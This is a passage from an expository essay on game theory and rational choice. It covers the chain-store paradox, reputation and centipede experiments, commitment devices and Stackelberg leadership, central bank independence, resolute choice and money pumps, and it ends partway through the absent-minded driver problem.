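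In the last town, the chain has no later competitor to deter, so it would cooperate with an entrant, and the competitor therefore enters. What happens in the nineteenth town cannot affect the twentieth, so the chain would cooperate there as well. The same argument applies to each earlier town, back to the first. All 20 competitors enter, and the chain cooperates every time, for a total payoff of 40.

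A chain that frightened everyone away would get 100. Even if it had to fight the first 11 competitors before the rest stayed out, it would get 45. Selten's intuition was that the threat might well deter competitors until late in the game. But a competitor who reasons by backward induction should enter the twelfth town even after watching 11 fights, because it must treat all 11 fights as mistakes that have no bearing on the next town.

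Rosenthal responded by dropping the assumption that players are certain of one another's rationality. He asked people to imagine choosing between a sum of money and a gamble on an anonymous but very sensible stranger, who would either take $1 for himself and give them $1 million, or leave everyone with nothing. Most people said they would accept somewhat less than a million to avoid depending on the stranger.

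Small doubts of this kind can grow as one reasons backward. In his own, longer centipede game, Rosenthal assumes that players are more likely to make the better move when more depends on it, with a probability of 0.5 plus 0.4 times the difference in payoff, up to a maximum of 1. At the last node the difference is 1, so the player stops with probability 0.9. The possibility of a mistake there makes continuing more attractive one node earlier, where the probability of stopping is 0.78. At the node before that, it is about 0.64, and it reaches zero before the calculation gets back to the first node. Rosenthal argues that similar reasoning would keep most competitors out of the chain's towns.

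### Deterrence from a small doubt

In 1982, Kreps and Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, explained deterrence without assuming that the chain makes mistakes. They still required every action to be optimal when a player takes it, but they added a small doubt about the chain's payoffs. The chain might be tough, meaning that it prefers fighting to cooperating. An ordinary chain may then want to fight so that later competitors will think it might be tough.

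With Selten's payoffs, a competitor enters if it thinks the probability of a fight is below one half. An ordinary chain cooperates in the last town, so the competitor there stays out only if it thinks the probability that the chain is tough is at least one half.

An ordinary chain that cooperates in the second-to-last town reveals that it is ordinary, and gets 2 there and 2 in the last town, for a total of 4. If it fights, it gets nothing there but may scare off the last competitor, which is worth 5. When toughness is unlikely, it can't fight every time, because the last competitor would then learn nothing from a fight. In equilibrium, it fights with a probability that leads the last competitor, after seeing a fight, to believe the chain is tough with probability one half. If the probability of toughness was *q* before the fight, Bayes' rule makes the total probability of a fight 2*q*, because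 *q*/(2*q*) is one half. The competitor in the second-to-last town therefore stays out if a fight is more likely than not, which means *q* is above one quarter.

With *n* towns left, including its own, a competitor stays out if *q* is above (1/2)*ⁿ*. If *q* is 1 per cent, the first 14 competitors stay out, because the threshold is about 0.8 per cent with seven towns left and about 1.6 per cent with six. An ordinary chain can then expect 14 × 5 from those towns and 6 × 2 from the others, or 82, compared with 40 when nobody has any doubt.

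These competitors gave a fight a positive probability from the start, so seeing one does not contradict their beliefs, and Bayes' rule determines what they should conclude from it. The result depends on which doubt they have. If they suspected only that the chain might always cooperate, fighting would not help it, and they would all enter.

The ordinary chain fights only when the effect on later competitors is worth the cost, never out of loyalty to a plan, so it always cooperates in the last town. The entry game with a single town has no later competitors either, and the entrant stays out only if it already thinks the incumbent is probably tough. Reputation can therefore explain why a firm with a long future starts a price war, but it gives the ordinary incumbent in the original entry game no reason to fight.

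### How people play centipede games

McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, had pairs of people take turns either taking the larger part of a pile of money or passing. Taking ended the game and left the other player with the smaller part. Each pass increased both parts by the same factor. The standard equilibrium concepts predict that the first player takes the money immediately, but the subjects did not play that way.

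One possible reason is a version of the reputation argument. Selfish players who think that others may be altruists have an incentive to pass as an altruist would, according to the teaching site EconPort. Another possible reason is that people sometimes experiment or press the wrong key. Experience also seems to matter. *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015), a replication with ten rounds and anonymous partners, found that play moved towards the subgame-perfect equilibrium somewhat faster than in the original.

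In a 1998 experiment with a 12-node game, Rosemarie Nagel and Fang Fang Tang had both players choose in advance the node at which they would take the money, if the game got that far, instead of taking turns. *Cognitive hierarchies for games in extensive form* (Lin and Palfrey, 2024) reports that only 0.5 per cent of the outcomes matched the equilibrium. People therefore depart from the equilibrium even when they never see the other player make a surprising move.

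Lin and Palfrey compare the two ways of playing with data from an experiment by Bernardo García-Pola and colleagues (2020). In the sequential version, 352 subjects each played one of four centipede games, and the comparison uses only their first match. In the simultaneous version, 151 subjects chose stopping points for 16 games, including those four, without learning any results between games.

Lin and Palfrey expected the sequential games to end earlier in three of the four cases. In their model, some players move at random, and the others think that everyone else reasons less deeply than they do but revise their opinion of an opponent as the game proceeds. In sequential play, a random player who tosses a coin at each of three nodes will pass every time with probability one eighth, whereas one who picks among the four available plans will choose "always pass" with probability one quarter.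 Random players who keep passing are therefore rarer in sequential play, so a player who reaches a late node has more reason to think that the opponent is sophisticated and about to take the money.

As predicted, the three games ended earlier when people took turns, although in one of them the difference was small and only marginally significant on one test. The fourth game, for which the model made no such prediction, did not show the effect. These results suggest that people treat earlier moves as evidence about the person they are playing, as Binmore says they should. But here the evidence leads them to stop sooner, so learning from an unexpected move does not always favour cooperation.

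None of these experiments can refute Aumann's theorem, because the subjects had no common knowledge of one another's rationality. The experimenters also controlled the amounts of money, but not how much the subjects cared about each other. But the experiments do show that subgame perfection predicts behaviour badly when theorists treat the money as the payoffs and assume that everyone is known to be rational.

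### The last node

Bob's choice at node 4 of Aumann's centipede game raises none of these problems about belief, because nobody moves after him. He gets 6 by stopping and 5 by continuing. Aumann, Binmore and Stalnaker can disagree about what Bob should expect from Ann at node 2, but by the definition of rationality they share, he should stop at node 4. By the same definition, the incumbent in the entry game should accommodate.

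A policy-level theorist rejects that definition. Suppose Ann can read Bob's policy before she moves and plays her best response to it. If his policy is to stop at node 2, she stops at once and he gets 1. If it is to continue at node 2 and stop at node 4, she stops at node 3 and he gets 3. If it is to continue at both nodes, she continues too and he gets 5. The last policy is best for Bob, but it requires him to give up a payoff of 1 at node 4, after Ann has made all her moves.

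Dekel and Gul would resist this reasoning. They trace the puzzles about backward induction and Newcomb's problem to the same mistake of assuming that a prediction about your behaviour would still be correct if you behaved differently. They would take both boxes. A one-boxer replies that this assumption is reasonable when the predictor is reliable. Settling what Bob should believe after a surprise would not resolve that disagreement, because at node 4 he already knows everything that matters to his payoff.

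## What a player gains by committing in advance

In the original entry game, the incumbent wants entrants to believe that it will fight, but it cannot commit to fighting. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, studied what people can achieve when they can commit. His main claim was that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Schelling recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that the idea came to him in graduate school, while he was reading reviews of the founding book of game theory.

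### Bets, burned bridges and lawsuits

Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows this. The buyer says he won't pay more than $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe him, because the buyer would rather pay $19,000 than lose the house. Now suppose the buyer first makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Buying at $19,000 would then leave him $4,000 worse off instead of $1,000 better off, so his refusal to pay more than $16,000 is sincere. If the seller would rather take $16,000 than keep the house, the buyer gets it at that price.

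Burning a bridge works in a similar way. An army that cuts off its own retreat has to fight, so an enemy who was counting on a retreat may decide not to attack. Schelling compares this to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which is about who could still have prevented an accident. A driver who speeds up until he cannot stop leaves that chance to the other driver, who then has to yield.

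This tactic fails if the other side would rather have the collision. In an example from Slantchev's *National Security Strategy* (2014), a challenger escalates a crisis. The defender can capitulate, for a payoff of −10, or resist and leave the last choice to the challenger. A weak challenger gets −12 by attacking and −10 by backing down, so it backs down and the defender gets 10. A tough challenger gets −1 by attacking, so it attacks and the defender gets −15.

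Commitment is also useful for making promises. Schelling points out that corporations have a legal "right" to be sued, which allows them to borrow money and sign contracts. A kidnapper and the victim he would like to release may find no way to bind the victim not to go to the police. According to the lecture notes *Credible commitments*, a player who makes a threat has to give something up if it fails, while one who makes a promise has to do so if it succeeds.

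A commitment is only useful if it still holds when its maker wants to escape it. In the house example, the seller could offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet and threaten to sell for $16,000 otherwise, leaving the third party with nothing. Once a threat has failed, both sides would prefer to undo it, so any loophole the target can see makes the threat less convincing beforehand. Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to bind themselves. If they had one, the first to use it would win, although two parties who used it at the same time could end up in a stalemate.

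### Adding a commitment move to the entry game

Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, recommends representing a commitment as an earlier move in the game tree. Suppose the incumbent can begin by signing a contract that forces it to fight any entrant, and the entrant sees whether it has signed. Backward induction then works as follows:

1. If the incumbent has signed, the entrant gets −1 by entering and 0 by staying out. It stays out, and the incumbent gets 2.
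2. If the incumbent has not signed, the firms play the original game. The entrant enters, the incumbent accommodates, and each firm gets 1.
3. At the start, the incumbent compares 2 with 1 and signs.

The contract raises the incumbent's payoff from 1 to 2, and the incumbent never has to fight. The contract can leave accommodating possible as long as it sets a penalty of more than 1 for doing so, because fighting is then the better choice once the entrant is in.

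The entrant has to see the contract. If it can't, its decision cannot depend on whether the incumbent signed, and the game has the same payoff table as the original, with "sign" in place of "fight". Staying out is still a best reply for an entrant that is sure the incumbent has signed. But an entrant that expects no contract will enter, and an incumbent that signed anyway then has to fight a price war without having deterred entry.

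Spending money early can have the same effect as a contract. Rasmusen's example is a lawsuit brought only to extract a settlement. Suppose filing costs the plaintiff $1,000, and a trial would cost him another $5,000 and win him $2,000 on average. The defendant's own trial costs would be $10,000. The plaintiff would drop the case before trial, so the defendant refuses to settle, and the plaintiff has no reason to sue. But if the plaintiff pays his lawyer a nonrefundable $5,000 in advance, a trial costs him nothing more, so he would go through with it. The defendant now expects to lose $12,000 at trial. If the plaintiff can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, he can settle for $12,000 and gain $6,000 after his own costs.

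*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) describes a procedure that finds every outcome a player can bring about by committing first. It covers two-player games without hidden moves, and commitments that don't involve randomising. When the other player chooses between two branches, the committed player can steer play to an outcome on one branch if it can bring about an outcome on the other that is worse for the player choosing.

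In the entry game, the incumbent can keep the entrant out by committing to answer entry with a price war, since entry would then give the entrant −1 and staying out gives it 0. It can also bring about entry by committing to accommodate, since entry would then give the entrant 1. It cannot bring about a price war, because the entrant can always avoid one by staying out. The incumbent prefers to keep the entrant out, which gives it 2.

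### The leader's payoff

When one player commits and the other sees the commitment and responds, game theorists call them the leader and the follower. The leader's payoff, or Stackelberg payoff, is the most the leader can get when the follower always chooses a best reply. The name comes from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. If *x* is the leader's strategy and *u₁* is the leader's payoff, it is

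max *u₁(x, y)* over all pairs in which *y* is a best reply to *x*.

If the follower has several best replies, this definition assumes that the follower picks the one that is best for the leader. The following game shows how much a leader can gain. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If the players choose simultaneously, the row player chooses Top, which is better by 1 whatever the column player does. The column player's best reply is Left, so the row player gets 2. If the row player can commit to Bottom, the column player chooses Right, and the row player gets 3.

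A random commitment is better still. If the row player commits to playing Top with probability *p*, Left is worth *p* to the column player and Right is worth 1 − *p*, so Right is a best reply as long as *p* is at most 1/2. The row player's expected payoff against Right is 4*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + *p*. Within that limit, it is highest at *p* = 1/2, where the row player gets 3.5 and the column player's payoff falls from 1 to 0.5.

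When *p* is exactly one half, the column player is indifferent between Left and Right. The row player would get only 1.5 if the column player chose Left, but can avoid this risk by making *p* slightly smaller and still get almost 3.5. The column player must also see the probabilities without seeing which row comes up. Otherwise the column player would play Left against Top and Right against Bottom, and the row player would average only 2.5, which is less than they would get by committing to Bottom.

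The incumbent never has to carry out its contract, but a row player who commits to Bottom has to follow through every time. Once the column player has chosen Right, the row player gets 3 from Bottom instead of the 4 that Top would give.

von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved that leading is never a disadvantage in two-player games of this kind, provided that the leader can commit to any mixture of moves. Ties can produce more than one possible payoff for the leader, so their result compares sets of payoffs. The leader's highest payoff is at least as high as in the best Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, and the lowest is at least as high as in the worst one. The first part is easy to see. The leader can always commit to its own strategy from the best Nash equilibrium, and the follower's strategy from that equilibrium is then a best reply.

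The proviso about mixtures is necessary. Suppose two players each show one side of a coin, and the leader wins 1 if the sides match and loses 1 if they don't. A leader who has to commit to heads or tails always loses, while one who can commit to tossing the coin breaks even, as in the simultaneous game.

Partial commitment can also hurt the leader. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2022), in *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, study leaders who can only commit to a range of actions and choose from it later. If the available ranges divide up the leader's actions without overlapping, the leader's payoff stays between its payoff from moving simultaneously and the full Stackelberg payoff. With other sets of ranges, the leader can get less than its lowest payoff from moving simultaneously.

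### Governments that cannot bind themselves

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Kydland and Prescott applied this reasoning to government policy. Suppose a government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain, but would build levees to protect any houses that were there. People who foresee this build the houses, and the government then pays for the levees. If they knew the government would never build levees, they would not build there. The government is in the same position as an incumbent that accommodates every entrant.

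Their main example concerns inflation. Unemployment falls below its normal rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. To put numbers on this, suppose the normal rate is 5 per cent, and each point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by one point. Let society's loss be unemployment plus one eighth of the square of inflation:

loss = 5 + (expected inflation − actual inflation) + (actual inflation)²/8.

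A government that chooses inflation after people have formed their expectations minimises this loss by choosing 4 per cent, whatever they expect. The table compares that choice with zero inflation.

| Society's loss | Government chooses 0% | Government chooses 4% |
|---|---|---|
| **People expect 0%** | 5 | 3 |
| **People expect 4%** | 9 | 7 |

Within each row, 4 per cent inflation is better by 2. But people who understand the government's situation expect 4 per cent, so unemployment stays at 5 per cent and the loss is 7. If the government could bind itself to zero inflation and people knew it, the loss would be 5. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because the best plan stops being the best choice once people have acted on their expectations of it.

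The government in this example shares the public's goals and is not short-sighted. Kydland and Prescott write that it is "hard to fault" a policymaker who makes the best choice at each point. But such a policymaker does worse than one who follows a rule, because the public forms expectations about how policymakers will choose.

In 1985, the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed handing the decision to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. In the example, a governor who gives inflation twice the weight society does would choose 2 per cent. People would expect this, and society's loss would be 5.5. The governor needs no willpower to follow through, because she still prefers 2 per cent when the time comes.

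### Whether independent central banks keep inflation down

Most recent studies find lower inflation in countries whose laws give the central bank more independence, according to Eijffinger and de Haan's survey, *Central Bank Independence and Accountability* (2026). The benefits may take time to appear, since *Long run inflation* (Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli, 2025) found a much larger effect in the long run than in the short run. The Cyprus Mail's *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability* (2026) reports a European Central Bank study of 155 central banks, which found that the average reform between 1990 and 2020 raised credibility by 6 per cent after ten years. The study measured credibility by how close inflation came to its official target.

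It is hard to tell how much of this the laws caused, because countries that dislike inflation may be more likely both to pass such laws and to keep prices stable. *Estimating the Effect of Central Bank Independence on Inflation* (Baumann 2020) used a method designed to isolate the causal effect and did not find strong support for the claim that long periods of independence necessarily lower inflation.

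Laws may also be a poor measure of how independent a bank is in practice. Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, examined 132 changes of governor in 28 economies since 2000. In countries where most changes were politically motivated, long-term inflation expectations were about one percentage point above target, while expectations stayed close to target in countries with no such changes. Scores for legal independence showed no similar relationship with expectations. After governments announced politically motivated changes, interest rates fell, and inflation and growth rose. This fits the theory that a government is tempted by a short-term gain, but a government may also replace a governor because the economy is already changing, and the researchers could only partly control for that.

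These findings fit Schelling's point that a commitment is weak if its maker can easily undo it. Rogoff made a similar point about central banks, writing that the letter of the law means little without political support (reproduced in the Unassuming Economist's *Central bank independence*). In a May 2026 speech, *The quiet erosion of central bank independence*, Schnabel, a member of the European Central Bank's executive board, warned that political attacks could do lasting damage to confidence in central banks.

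### Devices and resolve

The bet on the house, the incumbent's contract and the lawyer's prepaid fee are all commitment devices, which are things outside the agent's will that remove an option or make it more expensive. Appointing a strict governor also changes the game by giving the decision to someone with different preferences.

Commitment devices are consistent with subgame perfection because adding one changes the game. An incumbent that signs the contract and would then fight is following the subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game in which it can sign. Rasmusen considers keeping the original tree and accepting equilibria that are not subgame-perfect, but he prefers to add a move because this lets the theorist specify which actions a player can commit to. Accepting those equilibria would allow every threat, including those that nobody can enforce.

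The dispute is about agents who would carry out the plan without a device to bind them. Suppose an incumbent without a contract planned to fight, and the entrant came in anyway. The incumbent still fights, purely because fighting was part of the best plan, even though its payoffs already include any shame at backing down. Defenders of such resolve think it can be rational and can bring the same benefits as a contract if entrants can recognise it. The same question arises for a farmer who has promised to repay a neighbour's help with the harvest and has already received that help.

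### Britain's letters of last resort

In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a player is bound by a device or by its own resolve. Each new British prime minister handwrites identical letters to the commanders of the country's four nuclear-armed submarines, with orders to follow if a nuclear attack has destroyed the government. According to Forces News, the possible orders are thought to be these four: retaliate, don't retaliate, use your own judgement, or join the American or Australian forces if possible. Gower (2019), a retired rear admiral who was responsible for nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence, explains in *United Kingdom* that the letters are meant to deter an enemy who hopes to prevent retaliation by killing Britain's leaders and cutting its communications.

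Landis and Schwartzbach treat a letter ordering retaliation as a device that makes retaliation automatic, provided that the commanders obey. By the time a commander opens it, the prime minister is dead and cannot reconsider. Without the letter, retaliation would not be subgame-perfect, because it could no longer save anyone at home.

But after opening the letter, the commander can still choose whether to launch the missiles. Gower says the submarines have no physical or electronic locks that would stop a launch, and that a commander must complete a long series of checks before opening the letter. If years of training have made obedience what the commander most wants, the letter works like the appointment of a strict governor. If the commander would prefer not to launch and does so only because the plan requires it, retaliation depends on the commander's resolve.

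Secrecy creates a further problem, because only the prime minister knows what the letter contains. Gower argues that an enemy can never rule out retaliation, whatever the prime minister wrote. But then the prime minister could order the commanders not to retaliate without weakening the deterrent. The letter is like a contract that the entrant cannot see. A prime minister who thinks retaliation would be pointless killing has no reason to order it, unless enemies can judge what kind of person would write such an order.

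## One agent over time: keeping to a plan or choosing afresh at each step

A person can need resolve even without an opponent, because they may later want to abandon a plan they made earlier. Their later self moves second, as the incumbent does after the entrant. If subgame perfection is a standard of rational choice, it should apply to these choices too.

### Three ways to deal with a change of mind

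The economist Robert Strotz wrote about this problem in 1956. According to McClennen (1990), in *Connections*, the technical parts of Strotz's article mostly concern people who overvalue consumption in the near future compared with later consumption. Suppose a saver has money that will bring him 6 units of enjoyment if he spends it on Tuesday and 10 if he spends it on Wednesday. Each day he counts that day's enjoyment in full and any later enjoyment at half. On Monday he can leave the money within reach, or lock it away until Wednesday for a fee that cuts the enjoyment to 8.

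| Course of action | Value to him on Monday | Value to him on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| **Leave it within reach, spend on Tuesday** | 3 | 6 |
| **Leave it within reach, wait until Wednesday** | 5 | 5 |
| **Lock it away** | 4 | 4 |

On Monday he would most like to leave the money within reach and wait, but on Tuesday he would rather spend it. Lotito, in *Resolute Choice in interaction*, describes three ways in which an agent can choose in such a tree:

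- **Myopic choice.** The agent does whatever looks best at each point, without asking whether it will stick to its plan. The saver leaves the money within reach on Monday, intending to wait, and then spends it on Tuesday. By Monday's standards he gets 3.
- **Sophisticated choice.** The agent predicts what it will prefer later and picks the best plan that it would actually carry out. The saver knows he would spend the money on Tuesday, so he compares 3 with 4 and pays to lock it away.
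- **Resolute choice.** The agent adopts the plan that is best at the start and carries it out, even where it would otherwise prefer to depart from it. The saver leaves the money within reach, waits, and gets 5.

Sophisticated choice is backward induction with the later self as the second player. The usual example is Ulysses, who has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows he will want to stay with the sirens once he hears them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls this a wise choice given his preferences. It also reports the view that his choices over the whole voyage fall short, since he would have done better to sail past untied and continue home.

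### From separable choices to expected utility

The economist Peter Hammond's argument covers people whose tastes stay the same as well as people like the saver, whose preferences change with the day of the week. In *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988), he starts from the principle that behaviour should depend only on the consequences available, not on how a decision tree arranges the steps towards them. He proves that anyone who follows this principle in every tree, and whose choices satisfy a continuity condition, must maximise expected utility.

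The independence axiom is the most disputed part of that conclusion. It requires anyone who prefers lottery *A* to lottery *B* also to prefer a gamble that gives *A* with probability *p* and *C* otherwise to one that gives *B* with probability *p* and *C* otherwise, whatever *C* is. The philosopher Edward McClennen argues in *Consequentialist constructions* (1990) that Hammond's principle combines several separate conditions, three of which lead to the axiom as follows.

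Suppose an agent prefers *A* to *B* when those are its only options. Now suppose a chance event comes first, and the agent gets to choose between *A* and *B* with probability *p* and otherwise receives *C*.

1. By separability, the agent ignores *C* once it can no longer happen. If it reaches the choice, it takes *A*.
2. By dynamic consistency, the agent's plan at the start matches what it will do on arrival. It therefore plans to take *A*.
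3. By the equivalence of planning and acting, the agent ranks plans as it would rank the lotteries they produce if it had to pick one outright. It therefore prefers "*A* with probability *p*, otherwise *C*" to the same lottery with *B* in place of *A*.

This gives the independence axiom. An agent maximises expected utility if it satisfies this axiom, ranks all lotteries without cycles, and satisfies continuity. Continuity means, roughly, that no outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse even the tiniest risk of it for a real gain.

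Hammond later based the argument on regret. *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022) shows that only people who meet the independence axiom and its companion axioms can avoid predictably regrettable consequences in every finite decision tree. He means the results of mistakes that should have been apparent beforehand, excluding bad luck. He borrows an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, which would raise the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trivial. Then he realises that if he already owned the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio for it.

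### Why Machina and McClennen give up separability

Many people violate the independence axiom, as the economist Maurice Allais pointed out in 1953. *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?* (Wakker, 1997) gives a numerical example. A coin toss determines which of two choices an agent will face. After heads, it can take $40 for certain or an even chance of $112 or nothing. After tails, the choice is the same except that the gamble's prize is $100. The agent values its plans using a formula that gives extra weight to certainty, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman fitted to people's choices.

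| After heads | After tails | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|
| **Gamble on $112** | Gamble on $100 | 26.0 |
| **Take $40** | Take $40 | 25.7 |
| **Gamble on $112** | Take $40 | 25.6 |
| **Take $40** | Gamble on $100 | 23.9 |

The best plan is to gamble either way. But if the coin lands tails and the agent considers only what can still happen, the certain $40 is worth 25.7 and the gamble on $100 is worth 24.2, so it takes the $40. After heads, the gamble on $112 is worth 26.7 by the same formula, so it gambles. An agent that chooses afresh each time therefore follows a plan worth 25.6.

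A sophisticated agent can foresee this before the toss. It would trade the whole opportunity for a certain $40, even though the opportunity includes a plan it values more. It would also pay a little to make the $40 unavailable after tails. The agent changes its mind after tails because the $40 is then certain, whereas before the toss, a plan to take $40 after tails still leaves it gambling if the coin lands heads.

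Hammond's result implies that the fault lies in the agent's preferences. McClennen and the economist Mark Machina accept the preferences and reject separability. They think the agent should still take into account the gamble it would have faced after heads, because it bore that risk even though the coin landed tails. The agent then gambles after tails, carrying out the plan worth 26.0 without paying for a device.

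Machina supports this with a story about a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but to be fair she would rather toss a coin than pick one herself. She tosses, and Abigail wins. Benjamin argues that she should toss again, because she preferred a toss to simply giving Abigail the treat. She refuses, because he has already had his chance. If she ignored the first toss, she would have to keep tossing forever.

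The mother is clearly being reasonable, but a defender of separability can treat "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" and "Abigail gets it because her mother chose her" as different outcomes, of which the mother prefers the first. Once the payoffs include this difference, she can consider only future outcomes and still refuse. This reply is less convincing for the agent with the gambles, because the defender would have to say that $40 after tails is a worse outcome if the agent would have gambled after heads.

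Giving up separability also makes choices harder to work out. Wakker adds a third option after heads, an even chance of $100 or nothing. If the agent would gamble on $100 after tails, it prefers the new gamble to the certain $40 after heads, by 24.2 to 23.9. If it would take the $40 after tails, it prefers the $40 after heads too, by 25.7 to 23.9. So the agent must know what it would have done after tails to decide what to do after heads. In principle, it must also consider everything else that might have happened in its life, although Machina suggests that it can ignore events from long ago whose influence has faded. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, points out that the agent can no longer solve a tree by working backward from the end, and proposes more manageable procedures in which successive selves cooperate.

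### Money pumps

McClennen defends resolve on pragmatic grounds, arguing that we should judge a method of choosing by how well it serves the agent's own ends. A myopic agent with unusual preferences can lose money to anyone who understands those preferences, and a sophisticated agent may have to pay to protect itself. A resolute agent avoids both the loss and the payment.

The standard illustration is a money pump. Suppose someone owns *x* and prefers *y* to *x*, *z* to *y*, and *x* to *z*. Someone comparing flats on several features can have such preferences if they always prefer the flat that wins on more features. A trader offers *y* in exchange for *x* and a small fee, then *z* for *y* and another fee, then *x* for *z* and a third. A myopic person accepts every time and ends up with *x* again, minus three fees.

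McClennen thought that a sophisticated person would escape, and he is right if the trader leaves after any refusal. The person would accept the last trade, so accepting the second would lead to *x* minus three fees. The person prefers *y* minus one fee, so they accept the first trade and refuse the second.

Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, describes a more persistent trader, who makes offers over three rounds and repeats any refused offer in the next round. In the last round, the person accepts whatever is on offer, since it is an improvement and no more offers will follow. In the second round, the person knows that they will trade in the last round whatever they do now, so accepting means making one more trade in total, and they always prefer the result of one more trade. For example, if they have already traded once, accepting leads to *x* minus three fees and refusing leads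 to *z* minus two, and they prefer the first. The same reasoning applies in the first round, so the person makes all three trades, knowing from the start that they will end with *x* and three fees to pay.

A resolute person compares all four possible results before the first round. They would not choose *x* minus three fees when they could keep *x*. They might choose *z* minus two fees, and so trade twice and refuse the third offer. This works only if at least one result is worth choosing from all four, because if the cycle rules out every result, the person has no plan to keep to.

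McClennen thinks people can be resolute about a plan when abandoning it would leave both the earlier and the later self worse off, but he doesn't expect them to be able to keep to just any plan. The saver meets this condition. On both Monday and Tuesday, he values waiting until Wednesday at 5 and locking the money away at only 4. On Tuesday he would rather spend the money, for 6, but if he had expected to do that, he would have locked it away on Monday. Both selves therefore gain from a bargain in which Monday's self leaves the money free and Tuesday's self waits. But by Tuesday, Monday's self has already done its part, and the saver would get 1 more by spending the money than by keeping the bargain. The philosopher David Gauthier's defence of promise-keeping faces the same difficulty between two people.

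### What moves the later self

Rabinowicz agrees that resolve protects people from money pumps, but he denies that rationality requires it. He thinks the rationality of a decision depends on the person's beliefs and values when they make it. Whether the person can control their future choices matters to what they should do now, but only as one more fact about their situation. On this view, the pumped person can make three rational trades and still end up with a bad result.

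Rabinowicz compares such a person to a married couple who share their belongings but trade separately. The wife prefers *y* to *x* and *x* to *z*, while her husband prefers *z* to *y*. A trader can sell *y* to the wife, *z* to the husband and *x* back to the wife, collecting a fee each time. Neither of them has cyclical preferences, and each trade is rational for the person who makes it. The couple would do better to coordinate, but failing to do so doesn't make either of them irrational. He thinks a person who lacks control over their later selves is in much the same position.

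McClennen can reply that the analogy concedes too much. In the money pump, the person prefers *x* to *x* minus three fees at every moment, and no one else is involved. If a method of choosing leaves someone worse off by standards they hold throughout, it is odd to call that method a requirement of rationality. This reply shows that being able to refuse the last trade is valuable, but not that refusing it is rational when the time comes. A causal decision theorist can say the same about a disposition to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

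McClennen also needs to explain why the later self complies. As Rabinowicz interprets him, adopting a plan changes the agent's evaluations, so a person who planned to stop at *z* no longer prefers *x* minus three fees when the third offer arrives. That would explain why the person refuses the offer, but refusing would then be an ordinary choice of the preferred option, which defenders of separability can accept. Adopting a plan would work like appointing a strict central banker, except that the person changes their own preferences instead of handing the decision to someone else.

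Lotito describes the resolute agent as acting against its preferences when the plan calls for it. This more radical version faces a different objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that choosing this way would "defy the very notion of preference". If the agent cares about honouring its commitments, the outcomes should already include this. Once they do, the agent has no obvious motive to depart from its preferences. McClennen's defenders have to say that a plan can give someone a reason to act without making the act's outcome more attractive.

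Rabinowicz argues that a resolute agent faces a new decision at each step and could depart from its plan. He therefore rejects the objection that resolute choice simply adds to the tree a move that binds the agent to a plan.

He proposes a compromise he calls wise choice, in which an agent considers only the plans it expects to carry out if it adopts them, and chooses the best of those. A saver should leave the money within reach if he knows he keeps his resolutions, and lock it away if he knows he breaks them. This is sensible advice for choosing a plan on Monday, but it doesn't settle whether the saver with the stronger will is more rational on Tuesday.

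### The absent-minded driver

The people in these examples have preferences that change or that violate expected-utility theory. In another puzzle, the agent maximises expected utility and always wants the same things, but has a bad memory. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, imagine a man in a bar planning his drive home. The first highway exit leads to a dangerous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and if he passes both, he spends the night at a motel (payoff 1). The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed the other.

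His plan must therefore be the same for both junctions. If he always exits, he gets 0, and if he never does, he gets 1. He can do better by randomising. If he continues with probability *p* at each junction, he gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reaches the motel with probability *p*². His expected payoff is

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

The slope of this expression is 4 − 6*p*, which is zero at *p* = 2/3. The best plan is to continue with probability 2/3, for an expected payoff of 4/3.

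Now suppose he reaches a junction. Under this plan he gets as far as the second junction on two trips out of three, so three out of every five arrivals at a junction are at the first one. He should therefore think that he is at the first junction with probability 0.6. If he could choose a new probability of continuing for the rest of the trip, his expected payoff would be

0.6(4*p* − 3*p*²) + 0.4(4 − 3*p*) = 1.6 + 1.2*p* − 1.8*p*².

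This is highest at *p* = 1/3, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 under his original plan. He seems to have a good reason to change the plan, although his preferences haven't changed and he always knew that he would reach a junction. Yet a driver who continued with probability 1/3 at both junctions would average only 1.

Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that this is a paradox. They argue that a driver at one junction controls only what he does there. Whatever he does at the other junction he does when he is at the other junction, and he will reason in the same way there. He should therefore hold his behaviour at the other junction constant and ask whether to change his move at this one:

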